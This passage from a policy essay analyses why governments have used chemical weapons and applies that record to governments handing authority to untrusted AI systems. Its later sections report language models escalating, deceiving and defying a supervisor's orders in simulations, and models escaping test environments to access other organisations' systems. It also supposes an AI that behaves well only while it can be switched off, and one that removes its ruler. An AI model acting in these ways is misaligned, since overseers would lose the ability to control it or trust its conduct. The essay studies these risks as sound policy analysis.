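The best statistical evidence that desperation matters comes from Alexander Downes's *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures* (2006), a study of why governments in general attack civilians in war, although the law forbids it and it may not work. Downes analyzed wars between states from 1816 to 2003, controlling for other possible causes. Governments were more likely to target civilians when a long war of attrition had made them desperate to win and to save lives on their own side, and also when they intended to annex enemy territory. Downes supported the desperation argument with a case study of the British blockade that starved Germany in the First World War.

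Desperation in his sense is much milder than existential pressure. Britain was losing men at a terrible rate during that war, but no enemy army was near London. This milder desperation fits Iraq better than the survival explanation does. In early 1984 the Iraqi command reportedly ordered the use of gas because it considered its losses unacceptable, even though the regime was not about to fall.

The annexation motive helps explain other cases. A conqueror may want to remove civilians who threaten his troops or could rebel later. Italy was conquering Ethiopia. Iraq and Syria were fighting on their own soil, but the gas that emptied Kurdish villages and rebel-held Syrian towns served a similar purpose. This is only an analogy, since Downes's statistics do not cover civil wars.

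His results also concern whom governments attack, not which weapons they choose. Many of the people Iraq gassed were soldiers. Assad's air force was already bombing cities in July 2012 while his sarin stayed in storage. Desperation may therefore explain why a government becomes more brutal without explaining why it turns to gas. The Wilson Quarterly's *Victims of War*, a review of Downes's later book on the subject, points out another problem, that nobody has reliable counts of civilian deaths for many wars, but it does not dispute his basic premise.

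Downes finds in *Targeting Civilians in War* that democracies have been especially likely to target civilians when desperate. He thinks the United States avoided doing so in the Iraq wars of 1991 and 2003 because it won quickly against much weaker enemies. If he is right, a government's good conduct while it is winning easily is poor evidence of how it would behave if it were losing.

### Military usefulness

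Perhaps governments use gas only when it works. In a 2018 article on Syria, summarised by Kosal (2019) in *Article Review 114*, Geoffrey Chapman, Hassan Elbahtimy and Susan Martin examined whether the war would lead other states to conclude that they had more to gain from chemical weapons, or less to lose, than they had thought. For the 2013 sarin attack on Ghouta and the 2014 chlorine attacks in Hama, they assessed the gas's battlefield value, its value for hurting civilians, and the foreign response. They found that the weapons had limited military value and provoked a substantial reaction abroad, so other governments were unlikely to want them.

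Kosal replies that this does not explain the return of chemical weapons, or why Syria kept using them if they achieve so little. She wonders whether some states use them for other purposes, such as displaying a capability or undermining the international order.

The study's choice of cases may partly explain its findings. Hama is weak support for the claim that chemical attacks provoke a reaction that hurts the regime, since dozens of attacks there led only to an investigation. The study also stops before the 2018 chlorine attack on Douma, which surrendered a day later. CSIS's *Emerging Trends in Chemical Weapons Usage in the Middle East* concludes nearly the opposite, that Assad's use of chemical weapons "highlighted their military effectiveness". Much of this disagreement is about what counts as effective. Assad wanted both to stop rebel advances and to drive civilians out of rebel towns.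 Chlorine did little to achieve the first aim, but it may have helped with the second.

Usefulness explains many of the choices in the table. Italy, Egypt and Iraq used gas to reach people at river crossings and in caves, mountains and marshes, where other weapons worked badly. *Chemical Weapons and Gulf War Dog Did Not Bark*, an analysis of the 1991 war, suggests that fast-moving American ground warfare made chemical attacks less likely. Rebels in Karbala did not have that advantage. But usefulness does not explain why Saddam fired conventional missiles at Israeli cities and kept his chemical warheads in reserve, since gas would have terrified the inhabitants. It also does not explain why Assad used sarin in December 2012 but not in July, when he faced much the same enemy.

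What matters for a decision is how useful a ruler expects gas to be, and Saddam was convinced that it had saved his country.

### Regime security

Older research on why states acquire and use chemical weapons focused on foreign enemies. Gregory Koblentz argues that fear of military coups, insurgencies and domestic rivals also influences authoritarian rulers' decisions. He calls this theory regime security and illustrates it with Iraq and South Africa, according to the abstract in Pandora Report's *Koblentz on Viral Warfare, Cyber Security, Chem/Bio, and Nuclear Weapons Accidents* (2013).

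The theory fits Iraq's attacks on the Kurds, the sarin dropped on rebels in March 1991 and most of Syria's attacks. It also corrects a weakness in the pressure ratings, which measure the military situation and could miss a coup plot. A ruler who promotes officers for loyalty rather than skill weakens his army and may want chemical weapons to compensate. But fear of a coup may also make him reluctant to give those officers nerve agent. Saddam mostly kept chemical weapons from his regular military leadership, which would have protected him but made the weapons slower to use.

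Regime security explains very little about why Italy used chemical weapons in Ethiopia, Egypt in Yemen, or Iraq against Iranian troops. It is also a poor predictor of when rulers will use them. Authoritarian rulers nearly always have domestic enemies, yet most of these rulers never use gas. The Damascus bombing of July 2012 was one of the gravest internal blows to Assad, but no confirmed chemical attack followed for five months.

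### Military culture

In *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (1994), Jeffrey Legro argues that armed forces' beliefs and habits about how to fight help determine whether countries keep to limits on warfare that they all want. Navies and air forces in that war abandoned restrictions on submarine attacks and on bombing cities, but the armies fighting in Europe largely kept to the ban on gas. Legro argues that soldiers who saw gas as an awkward weapon for static fronts neither prepared for it properly nor pressed their governments to use it.

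This helps explain why Germany made thousands of tonnes of nerve agent without a workable plan for using it. Britain fits less well, since the head of its army proposed using gas in 1940 and the objection came from another soldier. E-International Relations' *Syria and the Future of the Chemical Weapon Taboo* quotes the historian Ulf Schmidt, who thinks scholars have underestimated how close the Allies came to a full-scale chemical attack.

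Culture cannot explain sudden changes. The same Iraqi forces used no chemical weapons against the coalition in February 1991 but dropped sarin on rebels in March. It also does not explain why Egypt gassed Yemenis in May 1967 but, as far as anyone knows, did not gas Israelis in June. Using gas can also create a military's habits. Iraq had a Chemical Corps for almost twenty years before its first mustard attack, but gas became a normal part of its offensives about five years later.

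### Expected impunity

In ten of the fifteen cases the victims had little or no ability to retaliate, and the attacker used a lethal agent in seven of those ten. In the other five the victims or their allies could retaliate strongly, and the only probable use of a lethal agent was by Iran, in a few small attacks. The sample is too skewed to give these fractions much weight. But the same pattern appears in decisions that a single government made a few weeks apart, when most other conditions were the same. *Chemical Weapons and Gulf War Dog Did Not Bark* concludes more generally that weak states may refrain from using gas against a much stronger enemy, even when their leaders are ruthless.

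Expected impunity explains the use of chemical weapons by Italy and Egypt, the attacks on Kurdish villages, and the repeated chlorine attacks in Syria. It also explains why sarin disappeared from the Syrian war after the American missile strike of April 2017. It explains Ghouta less well, because Obama had warned Assad a year earlier and UN inspectors were in the city. The explanation works there only if Assad had stopped believing the warning. It does not explain why Assad refrained from using chemical weapons in December 2024, unless he feared air strikes more than losing his country.

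The most serious objection is that many governments could probably have used gas without suffering retaliation in kind and did not. Richard Price and Nina Tannenwald made this point in *The Culture of National Security* (1996), citing examples that include the Spanish Civil War, Korea, France's wars in Indochina and Algeria, Vietnam, the Soviet war in Afghanistan and the American campaign against Japan. They concluded that deterrence alone cannot explain why states hold back. Tezcür and Horschig suggest that France did not need gas in Algeria because it had complete military superiority, though they admit that the question needs more research. Vietnam is an imperfect example because American forces used tear gas heavily. Still, lack of need is unlikely to explain every case on the list.

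Impunity also does not give a regime a motive to use gas. CSIS's *Rigid Structures, Evolving Threat* attributes restraint to a taboo, a lack of benefit, wider norms and deterrence, which often reinforce one another. Chemical attacks seem to happen when the opposite conditions combine. In most of these cases, a commander had a military problem that gas seemed able to solve, the people attacked could not retaliate, and earlier attacks had brought the regime little or no penalty.

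### How a rule erodes

Iraq and Syria both started with less lethal chemicals or small attacks. Iraq seems to have gone from tear gas in 1982 to mustard in 1983 and nerve agent in 1984. Syria carried out several limited attacks before Ghouta. An attack that kills a handful of people, or involves a chemical that police also use, leaves room for doubt about what happened and who did it. Foreign governments that would rather not act can then wait for more evidence. If they do nothing, the ruler learns that they are reluctant to respond.

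An invented example shows how quickly he might learn. Suppose he thinks it equally likely that foreign governments are serious about the ban or bluffing. Serious governments would respond to any small attack with a probability of 30%, and bluffing ones never would. After *n* unpunished attacks, the probability he should give to their being serious is

0.7ⁿ / (0.7ⁿ + 1).

It falls from 50% to about 14% after five attacks and to less than 3% after ten. But he could be badly wrong to apply this lesson to a big attack, because governments that ignore a few deaths may respond to hundreds. This may have happened at Ghouta. Price suggests in Good Authority (2017), a political science site, that Assad might have taken the weak response to the spring attacks as a sign that he could launch larger ones.

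Meanwhile the attacker's organisation changes. Crews gain practice, factories keep producing, and officers who had doubts see that their colleagues faced no consequences. Eventually the ruler may stop approving each attack himself, as seems to have happened with chlorine in Syria. Commanders then need no special reason to use gas, and attacks can continue even when the regime's survival is not at risk.

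Syria is a clearer example of this erosion than Iraq, where growing production would probably have led to more attacks anyway. Syria also shows that the erosion can be reversed. Chemical attacks were relatively rare for months after the threat of air strikes that followed Ghouta, and there was a lasting decline after the strikes of 2017 and 2018.

Weak reactions to chemical attacks may also encourage other governments to carry them out. Most countries tolerated Egypt's attacks in Yemen to avoid damaging relations with Cairo, and the Washington Institute considers this a precedent for the feeble response to Iraq. That seems right about the governments that tolerated the attacks, but there is no evidence here that Saddam drew a lesson from Yemen. Predictions that one violation would lead to many more have mostly failed. MERIP's *Behind the Chemical Weapons Campaign* (1989) quotes the French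 general Pierre Gallois, who expected chemical weapons to be "the standard armament" of many states between North Africa and Pakistan. Most of those states later joined the Chemical Weapons Convention.

A newer worry is chemicals at the edge of the ban. CSIS expects future violators to begin with riot-control agents and move on to industrial chemicals or incapacitating drugs, while spreading disinformation and obstructing investigators. E-International Relations gives an example from outside war, the 2002 Moscow theatre siege, which Russian forces ended with an incapacitating gas that killed at least 125 hostages. The article argues that a taboo is strong partly because people stop asking what justifies it, so its defenders avoid awkward cases that might force them to say where the line is. A government could then normalise such drugs in counter-terrorism, and later in civil wars, without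 openly challenging the ban.

### What violations do to the prohibition

Price, who wrote *The Chemical Weapons Taboo*, thinks the Syrian attacks strengthened the rule, at least at first. He argued in a 2013 guest post for the blog Duck of Minerva that a norm can remain valid after a violation, and should be judged by how the violator justifies himself and how others respond. Both sides in Syria denied using gas. Foreign governments and newspapers were outraged, and Syria had to join the Convention. Governments had reacted far more mildly to Iraq's use of gas. Price thought this fitted an old pattern of condemning gas in general while quietly tolerating it outside the industrialised world.

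Denial is weaker evidence of respect for the prohibition than Price suggests, because a government may deny using chemical weapons only to avoid the consequences of admitting it. However, the record since the 1980s supports Price in one respect. The prohibition became much better at stopping governments from admitting chemical weapons use, though its power to stop the use itself did not grow as much. Tariq Aziz acknowledged in 1988 that Iraq used chemical weapons and claimed a right to do so against invaders. Assad never thought he could say anything like that, even while he was winning.

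Price became more cautious. Four years later, after many chlorine attacks, he wrote that norms depend on punishment and that the failure to respond had no doubt encouraged Assad to continue. But he still saw no "stampede of would-be violators", and he noted that even the Islamic State had denied using gas.

In *Syria and the chemical weapons taboo*, Michelle Bentley (2016) argues that governments used the taboo strategically, to advance policies they wanted for other reasons, and that applying it to the war in Syria made the crisis worse. Her claim about strategy is easy to accept, since Iraq accused Iran of gas attacks for its own purposes and American officials had many interests in Syria besides the ban. But this barely weakens Price's position, because a government gains from invoking a rule only if its audience cares about the rule.

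It is much harder to establish whether the taboo made the war worse. In a reply to Price, the political scientist Charli Carpenter worried that the reaction to sarin might have had a "permissive effect" on killing by other means. Assad could have concluded that he was free to use bombs and starvation as long as he gave up gas. The disarmament deal also let foreign governments claim a success while the war went on. Price answers that about 100,000 people had already died from conventional weapons without moving any country to meaningful action, so the taboo did not displace a better policy. The evidence favours him for the period before Ghouta. Nobody can say what the United States would have done afterwards without the deal, so Bentley's conclusion is possible but unproven.

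Other writers argue that the prohibition is simply eroding. RAND's *A Norm in Crisis* (2018), published days after the strikes in response to the Douma attack, asked whether chemical weapons were becoming "a tacitly accepted weapon of war". It listed attacks by Syria and the Islamic State, the murder of the North Korean leader's half-brother with VX, and the poisoning of a former Russian spy in England. Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Erosion of the Norm of Using Chemical Weapons* later made a similar case, also citing Syria, North Korea and Russia, and blamed uneven enforcement. RAND's warning came when Syria's recorded attacks were, as it turned out, almost over. The poisonings of individuals are more troubling in one way, because neither Russia nor North Korea was fighting for survival, but they were far smaller in scale than gas attacks on towns.

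Tezcür and Horschig dispute the Institute's description of the ban as "once a universal red line". In a 2020 study of chemical attacks since the early twentieth century, including colonial wars and Middle Eastern civil wars, they conclude that the norm has always depended on who the victims are, and that outsiders respond weakly when they see the victims as beyond the civilised world. Their evidence includes Resolution 620 of 1988, which mentioned Iranian victims but no Kurdish ones, and the silence over credible allegations of gas attacks in Darfur in 2016.

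The responses of 2018 seem to support the theory that chemical attacks draw a stronger response when the victims are rich or Western. More than two dozen countries expelled Russian diplomats over the poisoning in England, although no one had yet died of it, while forty-three chlorine attacks in Hama had brought no penalty. But the cases also differed in location and attacker, and Britain had allies who wanted to show support. Ghouta fits the theory less well, because the people who died there were neither rich nor Western and the United States nearly went to war over them. The number of dead and the videos seem to have mattered more than who the victims were. Alliances matter too, since Iraq in the 1980s and Syria later had friends on the Security Council regardless of who their victims were.

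### Disputing a rule and disputing a case

A government accused of a chemical attack can deny the facts, as Syria did. It can also accept the rule but claim that it does not cover the case. Iraq called the gassing of Kurds an internal matter, and the United States maintained during the Vietnam War that the Geneva Protocol did not ban tear gas. Finally, it can reject the rule and argue that armies should be free to use gas, but hardly any government has done this since 1925. Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, came close in 1988, but even he added that Iran had started it.

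When a government claims that a rule doesn't cover its case, the rule can become stronger if other governments reject the excuse and close the gap. In 1969 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution, despite American objections, that condemned the use of all chemical agents in international wars, and the Convention later banned tear gas as a method of warfare. The rule weakens if the excuse works, as Iraq's did in 1988.

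The number of chemical attacks is a poor measure of whether the prohibition is eroding, because it also depends on how many wars are going on and how well people can report from them. Clearer signs of erosion would be governments openly defending chemical attacks or rebuilding stocks they had given up. On these measures the prohibition looks fairly healthy. The number of states outside the Convention fell from six in 2013 to four in 2017, and the United States destroyed the last of its declared stockpile in 2023. Syria's hidden munitions and the allegations about a secret unit in Sudan suggest some erosion, but Syria concealed its weapons and Sudan denies having any.

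Consistent penalties would also be evidence that the prohibition has survived. If governments punished friends and rivals alike for similar attacks, a ruler could no longer count on his allies to protect him. Governments have a poor record of doing this. Russia shielded Syria, and much earlier France, Britain and the United States helped to shield Iraq.

The most informative case would be a government that had gas, expected it to work, feared no punishment and still refused because it thought using gas was wrong. Such decisions usually leave traces only in secret files. Even the officer who objected to Britain's plans to use gas in 1940 appealed to the country's moral advantage, which is partly a practical reason.

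## What the record suggests about limits on empowering untrusted AI

A government losing a war has a reason to give its AI systems more authority than it would in peacetime, because they may act faster than its officers or replace soldiers it has lost. An untrusted AI is one whose aims or reliability its user cannot verify. Empowering it means giving it hard-to-revoke authority over weapons, money, infrastructure or its own operation. No government has openly gone that far, so the record on chemical weapons can only suggest where limits on such a step might fail. In that record, rulers were most likely to comply with the rules when they expected punishment for breaking them and still had something to lose.

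### The limits that exist in December 2026

The most specific limit covers nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser called this the first such statement by the two countries. Dawn reported that China's official summary echoed the statement. It provides for no inspectors or penalties, and the other nuclear powers did not join it.

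Donald Trump and Xi went further, at least in words, when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported more vaguely that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how the agreement will work. A commander could decide which operations count as major, and a person who only switches a system on is arguably "involved".

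The UN talks in Geneva concern autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without anyone approving the strike, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. On 21 November 2026, after more than a decade of discussion, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave a group of government experts two more years to develop an instrument. The experts may recommend making it binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), but the parties have not promised to do so. A month earlier, in a General Assembly committee, 163 states had called for negotiations. But the Geneva talks work by consensus, so a few opponents could block a treaty mandate. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* names the United States, Russia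 and Israel among the opponents.

The ordinary laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons and require attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, but no treaty expressly requires a person to approve each attack.

National military rules are more detailed but easier to set aside. The Pentagon's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, reissued in January 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but the deputy secretary of defense can waive this review for urgent military need. The waiver lets officials skip the review when a government has the strongest reason to take risks, though most procurement rules need some exception for emergencies.

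AI companies have their own safety policies, which they can rewrite. On 29 September 2026, executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers: each company monitors its models, has an internal team check the monitoring, brings in an outside auditor and puts a board committee in charge of oversight. The accord creates no legal duty. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord sets up no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method. It covers how companies build and release their models, but hardly covers what a government does with a system it already has.

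| Limit | Who accepted it | Legal force | How a losing government could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear decisions, 2024 | The United States and China | None | Delegate in secret, since nobody inspects |
| Human involvement in major operations, 2026 | The United States and China | None | Call the operation minor, or give a person a token role |
| General laws of war | All states | Binding | Claim that the system can tell soldiers from civilians |
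| Geneva talks on autonomous weapons | No agreed rule yet | None yet | Nothing to get round |
| Pentagon directive, 2023 version | The US military | Internal order | Waive or rewrite it |
| Company safety policies | Individual companies | Mostly voluntary | Put pressure on the company, or use another system |
| White House accord, 2026 | Six companies | None | Use a system it already has |

None of these seems likely to stop a government that expects to lose a war. The nuclear statement has the best chance, because few rulers want to give anyone else the power to start a nuclear war. But a ruler who fears dying in a first strike may want retaliation to go ahead without him. In January 1991, Saddam arranged for somebody else to order a chemical attack if he could not. A ruler who distrusts his officers might prefer to give that authority to a machine.

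A treaty would still need someone to enforce it. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares five international security arrangements for lessons about AI. It notes that the OPCW and the International Atomic Energy Agency depend on others, above all the Security Council, to act on serious violations. The United States, China and Russia can each veto action there, and all three are developing military AI.

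### How limits have fared under pressure

The war in Ukraine is the best test so far of human control over weapons. Both armies jam radio links, and a drone that loses contact with its operator is of little use unless software can finish the flight. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a Ukrainian attack drone whose onboard computer takes over for the last 500 metres. Dozens of Ukrainian units use it. Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026) describes a November 2025 strike in which a Ukrainian operator chose the target, probably a Russian tank, and the drone guided itself there after the link failed.

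Russia seems to have delegated more to software. In July 2026 its operators chose a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia as the target area and let software pick the exact aim point. The strike killed three civilians. Another Russian drone, the V2U, can apparently find and attack targets without an operator after launch. Versions Ukrainians recovered in late 2025 no longer had the communications equipment that would suggest an operator was in control. Salon cautions that such drones seem to be a small share of the millions both sides have used, and that reliable numbers do not exist.

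By the definition used here, Ukraine has probably been under medium pressure in these years. It has lost territory and is short of soldiers, but no ground force has threatened Kyiv since 2022, and foreign help has continued. Pressure on the Russian government has been low, yet the most autonomous drone described in these reports is Russian. As with gas, usefulness seems to explain the choice of weapon better than fear of defeat does, although Ukraine may have autonomous systems it has not disclosed.

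Ukraine has not rejected limits in principle. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua lists the country among the states that supported or would accept a binding protocol in Geneva, while Russia dragged out the talks. Ukraine risked little by taking this position, because Russia was likely to block an agreement. Some in Ukraine also take the argument from survival seriously. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* presents the issue as one of balancing survival, autonomy and ethics.

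Militaries' self-interest may be slowing the move to fully autonomous weapons more than any rule is. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, one expert warns that a drone flying 200 kilometres on its own could develop an error and endanger friendly forces or civilians. He expects drones to need operators for years.

These drones fall far short of an empowered AI in the sense used here. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company makes the Ukrainian drone, told NPR that its software uses simple image recognition and is very different from the AI in data centres. If the software fails, the army loses one drone or hits the wrong target. The war therefore shows how readily armies stop approving individual strikes when jamming makes approval difficult, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they would let a system run a campaign.

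AI companies have faced a different pressure, from competitors. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. OpenAI, by contrast, shelved the planned public release of a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

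Executives who fall behind commercial rivals may lose money and their jobs, but they do not expect to lose their lives. Anthropic's decision therefore cannot show what a government facing defeat would do, though it suggests that a voluntary limit can weaken under much milder pressure. OpenAI's decision cannot show that restraint would survive a real emergency either, because the company had other models to sell and could wait. OpenAI may also simply have been protecting itself, since a model that exceeds its authority endangers the company that sells it.

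Politicians can make a rivalry look more like a fight for survival than it is. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Trump said at the signing, "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," and that there would probably be no second place. A leader who believes this will treat coming second as defeat and, by the logic of gambling for resurrection, may accept risks that his actual position does not justify.

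### Comparing the two prohibitions

Published comparisons of AI with arms control often start from nuclear treaties. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, chose that model because it offers the longest record of hostile great powers verifying each other's promises. They mention chemical weapons treaties only as an alternative that might help with particular problems. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, draw on a wider history, including gas. They argue that arms control works when states want it and can carry it out. States want it when a weapon seems horrible compared with its military value. They can carry it out when the line between permitted and banned is clear, they can comply and check on each other, and few countries need to agree. By these standards, gas was probably easier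 to ban than empowering AI will be.

The ban on gas drew on a much older dislike of poison, and governments agreed to it a few years after gas had injured soldiers on a huge scale. Limits on AI have little such history. The phrase "killer robots" has helped campaigners create some stigma around machines that kill people. That stigma may not extend to a system that plans a country's offensives, runs its power grid or moves its money, although such authority could be more dangerous than control of a single weapon.

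Any soldier can understand a rule against using gas. Lamberth and Scharre doubt that "no AI" could work in the same way, because people disagree about what counts as AI and it has as many uses as electricity. Chlorine has many civilian uses too, but dropping it on a town from a helicopter plainly breaks the rule. Delegation to AI has no equally obvious point at which a rule is broken. An army can move from a drone that steers itself to one that picks the aim point, and then to one that picks the target, and each change looks small at the time.

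Delegation can also creep into nuclear decisions. Fujimoto and Benz describe an American military strategy to link forces through a shared network in which AI helps organise information for commanders. The strategy includes plans to integrate nuclear command and control. A president could keep sole authority over a launch but see only the information that software had selected.

States can evade a rule that is too narrow. Before the First World War, they had banned gas only when it was delivered by projectiles, so Germany's release of chlorine from canisters at Ypres in 1915 was, in Lamberth and Scharre's view, technically allowed. A treaty on autonomous weapons could leave a similar gap for AI that only recommends targets to a person who approves every one. It might work better to base limits on whether, and how quickly, people can stop a system and take back its authority. Engineers could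 test this in peacetime, though passing a test would not prove that the system would give up control in a war.

Outsiders would find violations of limits on AI harder to detect than chemical attacks. Gas leaves residues, injuries and spent munitions, yet the OPCW took more than nine years to report on Kafr Zeita. A decision by software may leave no visible trace, and Anews notes that public information does not always show how much people were involved in a particular attack. The V2U drone is a partial exception because analysts could examine its wreckage and see what was missing, but they could not do the same with software in an enemy's headquarters.

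Fujimoto and Benz contrast this with a missile treaty under which inspectors measured neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same. No comparable measurement can yet show that an AI system will cause harm. Lamberth and Scharre are somewhat more hopeful and suggest inspections, limits on the physical features of weapons, or restrictions on computing hardware. These measures might help count or limit AI systems, but they would not easily show how much authority a government had given one.

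A government could blame an AI malfunction for an attack it had wanted, which would further complicate attribution. Applying the OPCW's view on Kafr Zeita, that whoever delegates a decision remains responsible for it, could help prevent governments from using delegation to escape blame.

Retaliation in kind probably deters less well too. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, argue that "fear of enemy reprisal", rather than foreign condemnation, restrains armies in the heat of war. Their 2023 article cites James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that one side's violations almost always led to violations by the other. If a government gives an AI system control of its forces and its enemy does the same, both may be in more danger. But the enemy's delegation does not punish the first ruler to delegate the way a gas attack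 on his cities would. A ruler who expects his enemy to delegate anyway has a reason to do so sooner.

Another threat is sabotage. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2025 proposal for states to sabotage any rival that tried to dominate the others through AI. The threat might deter a secure government, but one already at war with the likely saboteurs would have less to lose by ignoring it.

The military value of AI may be the most serious obstacle to a ban. Lamberth and Scharre note that nuclear weapons are far more horrible than gas, yet states have kept them because they are uniquely useful politically. AI may be closer to nuclear weapons than to gas in this respect. Azhnyuk told NPR that a large advantage in capability can make an army "10,000 times more effective". He sells drones, so the number deserves little weight, but even a modest advantage matters to troops whose radios are jammed.

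However, an army can gain much of this value without empowering the AI, for example by having a person choose the target and software fly the last 500 metres. Armies would therefore give up less under a limit on granting AI authority that people cannot take back than under a ban on military AI, so the limit would be easier to accept. They would give up more under that limit if battles became too fast for people to follow.

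The Chemical Weapons Convention's greatest advance was to ban possession, so that inspectors could act before a crisis. It is one of only two major non-nuclear arms control agreements since the Second World War with verification requirements, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). According to Wasil and colleagues, the Soviet Union joined the ban on biological weapons, which lacked verification, but ran a secret programme with more than 50,000 staff. Western governments learned about the programme only after a scientist defected in 1989.

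A general ban on possessing AI is hard to imagine, because civilians use it everywhere. The 2023 study on nuclear verification therefore focuses on AI development that needs very large numbers of specialised chips, which seems easier to check. Such controls could slow the creation of new systems, but they would not stop a ruler from giving more authority to a system he already had, and they would miss the small computer inside a V2U.

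Governments could instead make it slow to give an AI system more power. Iraqi divisions in Kuwait could not have fired gas in 1991 even with permission, because they apparently had no chemical rounds. Likewise, a ruler cannot put an AI system in charge of nuclear missiles during a crisis as short as Assad's last one, which lasted twelve days, if the system has no connection to the launch equipment and engineers would need a year to build one. If the software is already in place, an operator might change its permissions within minutes. Lamberth and Scharre think it may be easier to ban a weapon before armies rely on it, which suggests that governments should act on nuclear command sooner than on drones.

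### When the weapon can turn on its user

Iraq's accidental gassing of its own men never threatened Saddam's hold on power, but an untrusted AI with enough authority could threaten the rule of a leader who used it. It might pursue aims he never gave it, or make a mistake serious enough to bring him down.

The earlier survival calculation can include this danger. Here *s* is the ruler's chance of survival without the system, *g* is what the system adds, and *r* is again the risk that foreign punishment removes him. Now let *c* be the probability that the system itself removes him. If these dangers are independent, he empowers it when

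(*s* + *g*)(1 − *r*)(1 − *c*) > *s*.

If nobody would punish him, *r* is zero and the condition becomes

*c* < *g* / (*s* + *g*).

The numbers below are illustrations and do not estimate the danger of any real system.

| Chance of survival without the system (*s*) | What the system adds (*g*) | Risk from the system he accepts, up to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.05 | about 5% |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 50% |

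Suppose *s* and *g* are both 0.2 and the system has a 40% chance of removing the ruler. Using the system raises his chance of surviving the war from 20% to 40%, but the risk that it removes him cuts his overall chance of survival to 24%. This is still slightly better than the 20% he had without it. A ruler who already had a 90% chance of survival would be foolish to take the same risk.

Part of this difference arises because a ruler who is more likely to fall has more to gain. A ruler who already has a 90% chance of survival can gain at most ten percentage points, so even a system certain to win the war would not be worth more than a 10% risk to him. For a ruler with a 20% chance of survival, the limit is 80%.

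Foreign punishment affects the secure ruler's decision much more than the desperate one's. If *r* is 10%, a ruler with *s* at 0.9 and *g* at 0.05 refuses the system even if it is perfectly safe. The ruler with *s* and *g* both at 0.2 still accepts the system if its risk is no more than about 44%.

These limits reflect only the ruler's concern for his own survival. An AI system that removes him might go on to harm other people, a risk he had no reason to consider. A gas attack also harms people who had no say in it, but it ends when the gas disperses. An AI system that controls weapons or infrastructure and no longer obeys anyone might keep causing harm, possibly outside the country that empowered it.

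The calculation also treats the decision as a single choice, although a government might renew the system's authority every month. A 2% monthly risk looks small at each renewal, but it adds up to more than 20% over a year. Months without trouble may also make the ruler more confident than he should be. Unpunished gas attacks gave rulers at least some evidence of how foreign governments would respond, but an AI system with aims of its own might behave well for as long as people could switch it off. Its good behaviour would therefore be weaker evidence of what it would do later.

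Nobody knows how large *c* would be for a real system. Fujimoto and Benz summarise two sets of experiments with language models. In a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, five models acted as national decision-makers in simulated crises. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. In a 2025 study of 12 newer models, Xu and colleagues found unrequested deception and simulated nuclear strikes that violated a supervisor's orders. The models in both studies are now old, and behaviour in simulations may not carry over to a real command. The results are weak evidence about the size of *c*, but they give some reason not to assume that it is zero.

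Incidents outside simulations support the same conclusion. Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Meta and OpenAI have also reported incidents during testing. None of these incidents came close to removing a government, but they show that the companies that built these models did not reliably keep them inside a test, which is easier than controlling a system with authority over an army.

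A losing ruler may also misjudge the risk. If his officers were as reluctant to bring bad news as Saddam's, they would hesitate to tell him that the AI system he was counting on had failed its tests.

### Doubts about the comparison

The record of chemical weapons use has too few cases to estimate how likely a government would be to empower an untrusted AI, and no government is known to have done so in a comparable crisis. An AI that advises a president may also tempt a government in quite different ways from one that controls weapons, so even a good comparison would not cover both.

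A more basic objection to the comparison is that an untrusted AI agent, unlike gas, might act on aims its user does not share. In this respect it resembles a general or a mercenary army, and dictators have long experience of protecting themselves from both. Rulers as suspicious of their own generals as Saddam was might refuse to empower an AI even while losing. Or they might prefer one to an ambitious general, because it has no relatives or followers in the army. Cases of rulers who called in dangerous allies might be a better guide to this choice than the history of gas.

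The most practically important objection is that self-interest may restrain governments better than stigma does. A ruler who gasses villagers may suffer nothing if foreign governments look away, but one who empowers an untrusted AI faces danger from the system itself, even if he has a veto in the Security Council and nobody learns what he did. The Ukrainian concern about drones endangering friendly troops is a small example of this restraint, which does not depend on inspectors.

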